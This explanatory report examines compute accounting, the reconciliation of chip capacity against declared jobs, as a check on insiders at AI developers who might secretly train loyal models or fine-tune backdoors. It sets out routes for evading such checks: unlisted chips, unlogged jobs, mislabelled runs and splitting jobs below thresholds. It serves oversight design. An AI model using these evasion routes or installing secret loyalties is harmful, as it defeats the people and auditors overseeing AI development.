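# Compute Accounting to Detect Undisclosed Internal Workloads at AI Developers

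## What compute accounting is and what it is meant to catch

Compute accounting is the practice of measuring how much computing capacity an AI developer had over some period and checking how much of it the developer's declared work explains. "Compute" means the processing work that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Large AI models need a lot of compute, people can count the chips that supply it, and a chip cannot spend the same hour on two jobs. A large secret job should therefore leave some capacity unexplained. This matters most when the person hiding the job works inside the company, perhaps at the top, and wants to use AI that nobody outside has seen to gain power illegitimately.

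### Chips, jobs and units

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Developers run tens of thousands of AI chips in data centres that they own or rent from cloud companies.

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, for customers or for the company's own staff. Each piece of work run on the chips, from a ten-minute experiment to a months-long training run, is called a workload, or job. A program called a scheduler queues jobs and assigns each one to free chips. Its log normally records who submitted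 each job, how many chips the job held and for how long, so it is the obvious place to start accounting for compute.

The usual measure of a training run is its FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips performed. People who run data centres tend to think in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip, from any manufacturer, in use for one hour. The number of FLOP per GPU-hour depends on how well a job uses its chips. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but a real job reaches only part of that speed. A thousand H100s running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours, which comes to about 4 × 10²² FLOP at half of peak speed and a tenth as much at a twentieth of peak speed.

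*Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same capacity. A fleet of 1.2 million would supply about 860 million GPU-hours in a month. The 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, a spread wider than the central estimate of Anthropic's entire use. Estimates this uncertain can't reveal a secret job from outside, so detecting one requires the developer's own records.

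*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers accounting for other ingredients of AI but favors chips. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that accounting for them would require a much more intrusive search. It also helps that only a small number of companies have computing power on this scale, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

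### The threat from inside

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They worry about heads of state and military officials, among others. Within an AI company they single out senior executives, who may already have, or may demand, the permissions that ordinary security relies on withholding.

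Such an insider might secretly train a model that is loyal to them. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. It lists an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary. Forethought sketches a scenario in which no other human needs to know. A chief executive who has already replaced most employees with obedient AI systems tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, until a military adopts one of them.

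The insider could also use an existing unreleased model instead of training a new one. A company has its strongest model before outsiders can use it, and an executive could demand sole access, citing security or productivity. The executive could then use many copies of the model to plan, hack or design weapons. This may take little compute, so a method that looks for large gaps could miss it.

In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that the dangers of secret loyalty depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the day. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) has since reported the first purpose-built test models that favour a specific principal under narrow conditions. The position paper states that people can already train such loyalties into openly available models in a way that evades black-box auditing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs.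 This is not evidence that any executive has tried it, but it does suggest that questioning the finished model is a poor way to detect a secret loyalty and that somebody should look at how the company made the model. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, code and logs because inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are much easier to notice during training than in the finished model.

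Compute accounting against insiders builds on the same study's recommendation that AI developers be transparent about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. More people could then notice illegitimate use and step in. For high-stakes uses such as military work or AI research, where transparency is especially important, the study recommends giving trusted outsiders detailed information and the public a redacted version. Even when secrecy is justified, for example by national security or trade secrets, the study recommends sharing the information with a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes much further and would show almost all experiments and training runs to the public at once, partly because that would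 make it much harder for companies and governments to abuse their power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a leader trying to seize power could switch off some transparency safeguards, but they give two reasons for optimism. Other powerful people would resist, because they would lose something if the information stopped. And many of those who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. The second reason seems more useful for compute accounting, since the accounts would still remove that easy chance even if a determined chief executive could eventually falsify them.

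A report of who used a developer's chips can mislead if it is incomplete, and whoever has the most to hide has the most reason to leave an entry out. Compute accounting tries to catch such omissions by checking the reported use against a known total for the chips. If an entry is missing, the reported use should fall short of that total.

### How the term got its present meaning

Compute accounting was first put forward because developers had no standard way to measure and report the compute behind their research. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that one or more AI labs account for a single project in great detail, as a pilot. It briefly noted that an auditor might find that an organisation had more computing power available than it reported using on a project, which could reveal unreported activities. It added that employees can better hold their employer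 responsible if they know how it allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues were cautious because accounting costs money and it was unclear who should see the results, and they did not want to make comprehensive reporting compulsory for everyone.

Two years later Jackson and colleagues, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called for compute accounting standards modelled on financial ones. A company with accounts at several banks can consolidate them into one set of books under common rules, but nothing similar existed for compute. They cited budgeting, environmental impact, fair access to computing and the risks of ever larger models. The proposal is mostly about helping honest companies keep better books. It also reports that many large companies had already built systems to log compute use by project, which is its most useful observation for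 catching dishonest insiders, although the records were sometimes inconsistent even between divisions of the same firm.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats compute accounting as a way for the cloud company that rents out the chips to estimate how much compute a customer has consumed. The size of the rented cluster multiplied by the length of the rental gives the customer's "compute budget", which might go on one large training run, several small ones or serving a model. The cloud company doesn't need to know which, because the total is an upper limit on any single job and so shows whether the customer could have crossed a legal reporting threshold. The cloud company also keeps its own billing data, which Heim and colleagues judged highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. These independent records are useful for checking on insiders too, but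 they don't exist where a developer runs its own data centres.

Baker and colleagues then changed the question from how much compute someone used to whether legitimate work explains all of it, and they state that their use of the term differs from the earlier one. They compare an estimate of the available compute with the declared uses, which ideally add up to 100% of it. In practice a high enough share is sufficient, because the remainder is then too small for a large undeclared job. Their setting is a treaty between states, where the suspected party is a government or a company and the workloads of concern use thousands of chips for months. The same arithmetic applies to an insider, but the party hiding the workload and the party it is hidden from are different.

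By late 2026 the idea had reached AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every GPU-hour as the basis for verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular report that an outside auditor checks. Both papers are motivated mainly by the pace of AI development and very little by the risk of coups, but the records needed for either purpose would be largely the same.

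### Three ways to hide a workload

A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million GPU-hours available over 30 days. Suppose approved projects account for 6.5 million of those and idle time for another 0.5 million. The remaining 0.2 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 280 chips running all month, are the residual, or unexplained compute. Someone who wants to hide a job has to keep its GPU-hours out of the residual or make the residual appear to have a harmless explanation.

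A developer could run an undisclosed workload on chips that nobody listed. It would then have more than the 10,000 listed chips, and work on the extra ones would not change the residual. Baker and colleagues distinguish an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre from one at a separate site. Dean and Larsen also worry about work done on compute outside the company. The remedy is a complete inventory of the chips the developer can use, including those it rents, because more careful job records would not help.

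Or they could use listed chips and leave no record of the job, by going around the scheduler or deleting the entry afterwards. Reconciliation, which compares two independent records of the same compute, is meant to catch this. The inventory includes the capacity but no job explains its use, so the residual grows. The weak point is idle time, because Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks as idle, and each of those is a plausible label for a busy chip.

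The remaining option is to record the job and lie about its purpose. Someone could log a run as a safety test, with the correct number of chips and hours, when it actually instils a loyalty in a model. The residual would then be zero, so it would not reveal the lie. Tying every job to an approved project, with a budget and a named person who authorised it, makes this harder because the liar must find a project to assign the job to. Somebody also has to check the record against the work the chips did and the power they drew. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) rightly treats this check as separate from the search for hidden compute, since success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

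Baker and colleagues use a similar breakdown and conclude that the whole system is about as good as its worst part, because a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection. Even an excellent scheduler log is of little use if an executive can rent a cluster on a separate account. A cheat could also split one large job across several routes and stay below the detection threshold on each. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin of safety, for instance setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the job it is meant to catch.

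An attack may also need no hidden workload. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker, possibly an employee, who tampers with training data to instil a secret loyalty in a model. The model could acquire that loyalty during an approved run on chips that were all counted. Compute accounting could show which run used the data, but the totals would look normal.

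### Hidden from whom

A workload is undisclosed when somebody has hidden it from people entitled to know about it, who might be colleagues, the board, an auditor or a regulator. A lot of secrecy at AI companies involves no such deception. For example, a team that keeps a new product from most of the staff, with the board's knowledge, is only keeping a project confidential.

Suppose a company trains a model large enough that the law requires a report, and does not report it. Many employees will know, because they wrote the code and monitored the run. The internal records are probably accurate too, since staff need them to allocate chips. An auditor who compares the scheduler log with what the company told the regulator therefore has a good chance of finding the omission, as does anyone who talks to an employee troubled by it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively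 simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effect, because they depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. There would be many accomplices to a large training run hidden only from the regulator.

When an insider hides a job from colleagues, the company itself may be among the deceived. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts the developer among the legitimate actors from whom a secret loyalty can be concealed. Few people know about the job, so few can report it. The missing or false entry is in the company's own records, so an auditor who checks the regulator's copy against them will find no discrepancy. But some colleagues have honest reasons to notice the job, such as engineers who are short of chips and finance staff who pay the bills. Dean and Larsen list internal conspiracies unknown to the leadership as a risk to any disclosure. They also expect that a duty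 to disclose would prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be very sure that they were not signing a false statement.

An internal check works against a rogue researcher. It works much less well if the insider is the chief executive, who would be the one ordering the check. The findings then have to reach the board by a route the executive does not control. Automation makes this problem worse. Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. As fewer people take part in that work, there are fewer potential witnesses. A secret training run carried out by obedient AI systems may have no human accomplices who could report it, but the run would still need chips.

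## Choosing the smallest job the accounts must catch

Whoever sets up compute accounts has to decide early how small a hidden job the accounts should catch. Very rough records would show a job that uses a fifth of a developer's chips for a month, but not one that uses a thousand chips over a long weekend. Records detailed enough to show the smaller job take more work to check and reveal more about the company's research. The first step in choosing is to estimate how many GPU-hours a feared project would use.

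### From a model to GPU-hours

The compute needed to train a language model depends mostly on its number of parameters (the individual weights) and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses this figure of six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six come from running the model forwards, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards to calculate how each weight should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, and fine-tuning it on another 170 billion tokens takes about 10²³.

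The rule sometimes needs adjusting. In some models, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters it uses count. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well, but the rule leaves out the compute used to generate the answers.

The next step is to divide by the work that a chip does in an hour:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

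The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, multiplied by utilisation (the share of that speed the job achieves) and by 3,600 seconds. With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a bill can be used to estimate total operations, as Egan and Heim note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

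### A developer with 500,000 chips

A developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents has 360 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, enough for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate above.

This fleet is small for a leading company today. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, was using 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A year earlier, even OpenAI had about 386,000, so the example resembles a leading developer in early 2025. Fleets have probably grown a lot since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

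The table shows how much compute four hidden jobs would take from the example developer. The costs assume $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, a range that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives from a survey of rental prices in August 2025.

| Hidden job | GPU-hours | Chips in use | Share of each month's capacity | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in one month | 69 million | 96,000 | 19% | $90–110 million |
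| 10²⁵ FLOP in one month | 6.9 million | 9,600 | 1.9% | $9–11 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP over six months | 6.9 million | 1,600 | 0.3% | $9–11 million |
| 10²³ FLOP fine-tune in three days | 69,000 | 960 | 0.02% | $90,000–110,000 |

Running a job more slowly makes it easier to hide. Spreading the 10²⁵ run over six months instead of one uses the same total compute but cuts its share of monthly capacity from 1.9% to 0.3%. A larger fleet also reduces the share. At OpenAI's estimated size at the end of 2025, the run would take about 0.6% of capacity over one month or about 0.1% over six.

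The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At 20% utilisation, the 10²⁵ run would need 13.9 million GPU-hours, nearly 4% of the month. Training at lower numerical precision would reduce the GPU-hours needed. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about twice the peak assumed here. An insider who could train at that precision, still at 40% utilisation, would need only 3.5 million GPU-hours, or 1% of the month. Anyone setting a detection threshold should assume the efficient version, since a capable insider has good reason to run the job efficiently.

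Converting between chips adds some error too. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and software as well as speed, so the conversions are approximate, though they are most accurate for training.

### How small a dangerous job can be

FLOP is a convenient measure for setting a threshold. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that training FLOP tracks capability and cost reasonably well, that outsiders can verify it, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the institute adds that FLOP tracks capability best when something restricts algorithmic progress, as its proposed treaty would. Nothing restricts that progress inside a leading AI company, where an insider may have better training methods than anyone outside.

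An insider also has little reason to train a large model from scratch when the company already has one. The treaty proposal therefore sets a lower limit for fine-tuning (10²³ FLOP) than for training (10²⁴ FLOP). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an example of how much a little extra training can add. OpenAI's o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning and used more compute for each answer, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, against 48% for its counterpart GPT-4o. Epoch AI argues that spending the same small amount of compute on additional pre-training would barely have changed the score.

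A June 2025 game-theoretic study by the research organisation RAND found that monitoring compute by FLOP thresholds alone would miss capable models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the study recommends combining compute-based detection with know-your-customer checks, which look at who is using the chips and what they intend to do. Inside a company, that would mean asking who submitted a job and for which project.

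Others share RAND's view. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that nobody should use training-compute thresholds alone. They disagreed about how valuable the thresholds are, with some considering them easy to measure and others considering them easy to game.

Any threshold will also go out of date. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If both trends continued at the example developer, a model that took 1.9% of a month's capacity to train could be matched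 a year later using about 0.16%, and a threshold fixed at 1% of capacity would miss the later training run.

A threshold of 10²³ FLOP is a reasonable target for catching substantial covert fine-tuning, but smaller jobs could also be dangerous. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 42 GPU-hours, which is about five hours on one eight-chip server. Researchers have already shown that removing the safety training from an openly available model can be easy and cheap, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge. Installing a sophisticated secret loyalty may well take more compute, but there is no good evidence on how much more. Misuse that runs an existing model needs no training at all.

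### What belongs in the count

The size of a job also depends on what people include in it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with a reported direct development cost of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. A law that accepted such a narrow count would encourage developers to move their spending into whatever the law exempted.

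Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for avoiding this. The main one is that developers should count all the compute a project used, including data preparation, teacher models, and versions that were trained and then abandoned. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidelines that would leave out abandoned versions. Counting these versions matters even more for catching an insider than it does for the law, because an insider could hide a secret model by passing it off as an abandoned version of another.

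Two of the principles are exemptions. A developer need not count the compute behind open models and datasets that it obtained free from others, partly because the information is often unavailable. Regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months, so that it can't exclude half-finished models by publishing them. The developer may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage safety work. It would have to justify this second exemption in writing.

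Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and require an itemised report that an auditor can check. They want separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a project can be cheap but compute-heavy, or the reverse. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

These principles measure how much compute went into a model, but a hidden job may account for little of that total. Most of the compute behind a secretly loyal version of a company's best model comes from the original, legitimate training run, and the hidden part might be only a fine-tune. The safety exemption in particular should not carry over to a search for hidden jobs, since an insider could file the fine-tune under safety research. A developer can leave safety work out of the total it reports for legal purposes,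 but the job still has to appear in its internal accounts. Estimates also need tighter error limits. A 1% error in the size of a 10²⁶ run hardly matters to a regulator, but it equals ten fine-tunes of 10²³.

The separate cost threshold transfers better. Renting the compute for the 10²⁵ run would cost roughly $10 million, and finance staff would probably notice an unexplained expense of that size. But the 10²³ fine-tune costs about $100,000, and the example developer's monthly bill would be around $500 million, so financial totals are no better than compute totals at revealing it.

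### How detailed the records have to be

A monthly total can reveal a hidden job only if the errors in the total are smaller than the job. A report that rounded every category to the nearest five percentage points could still show that 19% of capacity was missing. For the other jobs, suppose the accounts must be accurate to within half the size of the job, the safety margin that Baker and colleagues suggest. The one-month 10²⁵ run then requires accuracy of about 1%, and the six-month version 0.16%. The fine-tune requires 0.01%, equivalent to 50 chips running for a month. Probably no one could account for half a million chips that closely from totals alone.

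Shorter reporting periods make short jobs easier to detect. The three-day fine-tune uses 0.02% of the fleet's capacity over the month but 0.2% on the days it runs. Shorter periods don't help with the six-month run, which occupies the same 0.3% of the chips every day. A running total over several months is more useful for that job, because random errors partly cancel while the missing hours keep adding up. A constant error, such as a habitual overestimate of idle time, would also add up.

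Separate accounts for each cluster of chips make both jobs easier to detect. The six-month run's 1,600 chips are 8% of a 20,000-chip cluster. An insider could spread the job across clusters, but this is hard because the chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly and need very fast connections. This obstacle is shrinking. The experiments that Seferis and Fist describe cut communication by a factor of 500, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on a few dozen chips. Ansari reports that startups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

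Dividing the total by purpose works in much the same way. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. If the example developer did the same, the one-month 10²⁵ run would be 3.9% of its research compute. An insider could not easily hide a 69,000-GPU-hour fine-tune in a project with a monthly budget of 100,000 GPU-hours, so they would hide it in one with a budget of 10 million.

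Only a record of each job deals properly with the fine-tune, because an entry for 69,000 GPU-hours is as easy to find in a large fleet's log as in a small one's. But the insider can split the job into smaller ones. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They propose examining jobs well below the limit, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP for a limit of 10²⁶. They would then combine jobs from the same customer that run one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, and flag any combination that is too large or too fast.

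For a 10²³ FLOP fine-tune, the same ratio gives 10²¹ FLOP, or about 700 GPU-hours, which an eight-chip server can supply in less than four days.

Seferis and Fist designed their method for cloud companies and support it with arguments, but they have not tested it on real records. It would need changes to work inside an AI developer. The method first picks out the jobs that look like training, which helps at a cloud company with many kinds of customer but much less where a large share of the jobs really are training. It also checks every possible combination of jobs, and 30 jobs have more than a billion combinations. It is simpler to keep a running total of compute for each person and project, since no combination of their jobs can exceed that total. The log should also record which model weights each job started from. If a run is split into consecutive pieces, each piece must load the weights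 that the previous one saved, so this record would link the pieces even if the insider had submitted them under several projects.

### The price of finer records

Collecting the data is probably the easy part. According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies already record what hardware each customer requests, how long the customer uses it, network traffic and energy use. Ansari thinks billing records can already be used for monitoring, although each cloud company sees only the computing it provides. A developer already has scheduler logs for the chips it runs itself.

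Checking the records is harder because there are so many more small jobs. In a month the example developer has enough capacity for five jobs of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 of 10²⁵, or about 5,000 of 10²³. At 10²¹ the number exceeds 500,000. People could examine every job of the largest sizes, but for smaller ones software has to match jobs to approved projects and leave people only the exceptions. For cloud companies, Egan and Heim propose warnings that go off as a customer's accumulated chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold. The same kind of warning could work on project budgets.

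Finer records also reveal more. A competitor could learn something about a company's strategy from a monthly split between research and inference, but a full job log could show which experiments the company ran, at what scale, and which it repeated. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, warns that closer monitoring of compute could intrude on civil liberties, and notes how far cloud companies go to protect customers' data. Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies don't collect customers' code, data or training settings, because doing so would violate the customers' privacy.

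A developer already holds this information about its own jobs, so the privacy problem for internal accounts is mainly who else may see it. The developer can record every job, however small, and still give outsiders much less. Monthly shares would be enough for outsiders to look for a 10²⁶ run. Anyone looking for a 10²³ fine-tune needs access to the job log, and the insider should not decide whether they get it.

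## Listing all the chips a developer can use

Counting the chips a large AI company uses in 2026 takes some work, because they sit in many buildings, under contracts with many suppliers. The company may own hardly any of them. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The accounts therefore have to start from the chips a developer can use, since a list of the chips it owns could leave out nearly all of them.

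### What belongs on the list

A workable rule is to list every chip on which someone at the developer can start a job, whoever owns it. For each cluster, the list should give the location, the owner, the operator, the company that signed the contract, the type and number of chips, and the date they could first run a job. Total capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were usable.

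| Capacity | Who else has a record | What the developer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Chip seller, lender | Whether the list includes chips in storage and test labs |
| Chips it leases in a dedicated building | Landlord, chip owner, power supplier | When each rack could first run a job |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Whether the list includes every account and every short rental |
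| Chips of a parent company | Parent's finance and infrastructure staff | How much of a shared pool it can use |
| A cloud company's service that sells the developer's models | Cloud company | Whether its own staff can move other work onto those chips |
| Chips of subsidiaries and contractors | Their suppliers | Whether a fee for some other service includes compute |

A cluster's start date can greatly change how many GPU-hours it supplies. A cluster of 20,000 chips that starts work on the 11th of a 30-day month supplies 9.6 million GPU-hours that month, compared with 14.4 million if it starts on the 1st. The difference of 4.8 million is about 70% of what the example 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to use, and therefore estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Engineers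 usually run test jobs on a new cluster before the company formally accepts it, so GPU-hours should be counted from when the chips can first run any job.

When a developer is part of a larger company, it is hard to determine which chips to count as the developer's. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute in 2025 was between about a third and two thirds, and it isn't sure how cleanly DeepMind's work can be separated from, say, advertising systems. The company decides internally how to divide a shared pool of chips, and a senior executive may be able to change that division. A developer inside a larger company should therefore list the whole pool and record each allocation from it.

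Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI did not, at least before 2026. Epoch AI calculates that including or excluding this compute could change its estimates for the two developers by 10–25%. If a developer can't move research onto these chips, they don't belong in its capacity total, but they should have a separate entry because they run its models.

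Chips used by contractors and subsidiaries are probably the easiest to overlook. A contractor that prepares training data might rent its own chips and charge the developer a single fee. Dean and Larsen point out that such gaps can arise without explicit deception, because people are trying to make a reported number look good. They want each published report to state explicitly that the company is not doing this. Whoever signs that statement has a reason to have staff look for missing chips, although the statement itself doesn't identify any.

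### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic described its suppliers in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers. Anthropic also agreed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Under a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute.

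Very little of this would appear in a register of Anthropic's own equipment. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet started.

Signed contracts can overstate capacity as badly as equipment registers understate it. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of that either depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance or premises, or comes with a right to terminate. The list should include chips that have arrived,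 with contracts recorded alongside to show what is expected next.

OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders have to work out which chips it uses from partners and news reports. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a market newsletter's tally of compute contracts, lists OpenAI commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud and about $300 billion to Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

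The list of suppliers also changes quickly. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been looking for sites of only 20–30 megawatts because the giant ones are late (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). These smaller sites are still big enough to matter, because 25 megawatts of computing equipment comes to about 24,000 H100-equivalents at the average efficiency Epoch AI uses for a mixed Nvidia fleet.

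### Records that other people hold

An insider may control the developer's list, so the records that confirm it should come from people the insider can't instruct. A chip seller knows what it shipped and where. The owner of the chips has an asset register, which should match the serial numbers on the machines. A lender that financed the chips has its own reasons to want them counted. An auditor can choose racks at random from the list and look for them on site. To find undeclared chips, the auditor can then choose racks on site and look for them on the list.

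For rented chips, the main record is the cloud company's invoice. The auditor should get it directly from the cloud company, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. Cloud companies' published accounts are not detailed enough to replace the invoice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, observes that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of much larger totals.

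SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, SiliconANGLE reported. SpaceX later disclosed third-quarter revenue of $5.028 billion from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter without naming the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors compares the two figures but notes that neither filing connects them. An auditor with access to both companies' invoices could easily determine whether they refer to the same purchases.

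AIStockWire reports that Anthropic has minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under which it pays whether or not it uses the compute. A paid invoice under such a contract doesn't prove that the chips were available, so the auditor also needs the supplier's record of what it provided.

Power contracts are useful for finding sites, but they give only a rough number of chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment could be about 690 H100s or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 1,210 H100s. The contract may also include power for cooling and other overheads, which can raise a site's total to between 1.1 and 1.7 times what the computing equipment uses. A forgotten 25-megawatt building would stand out in a list of power contracts, but a thousand extra chips inside a known building would not. (Metering the power that the chips draw is a different and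 more precise check.)

All these records help only with suppliers that the auditor knows about. To find others, the auditor has to check every payment to a cloud company, a chip seller, a data-centre landlord or a contractor whose work might involve a lot of compute. The search should include subsidiaries and fairly small payments, since the 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost only about $10 million to rent. It would still miss any compute that the developer didn't pay for.

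### Checking GPU-hours against money

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The exact figure in the amended filing is $9,863 million, from unaudited accounts. Dividing that figure by a price per H100-equivalent hour gives an estimate of how much compute the money bought.

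At the prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per GPU-hour used earlier for the hidden jobs, $9,863 million buys between 6.2 billion and 7.6 billion GPU-hours. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so the average fleet would be 2.8 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's internal list showed only 1.5 million, Anthropic would need to explain a gap of 1.3 to 1.9 million.

But the price is uncertain. Those rates date from August 2025, and Anthropic states that its $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, without stating how much more. If the long-term price was $1.45 per GPU-hour and the short-term price was double that, the average fleet would be 2.3 million GPUs instead of the 3.1 million that a uniform $1.45 implies. The difference is 1.7 billion GPU-hours over the quarter, or about 25 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

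Prices also differ between chips and between buyers. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that an hour on Google's latest TPU costs 44% less to provide than an hour on a GB200 of similar speed. Google DeepMind also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's cost may be below $1 per H100-equivalent hour. A "compute and infrastructure" total may also include spending on things other than chip time.

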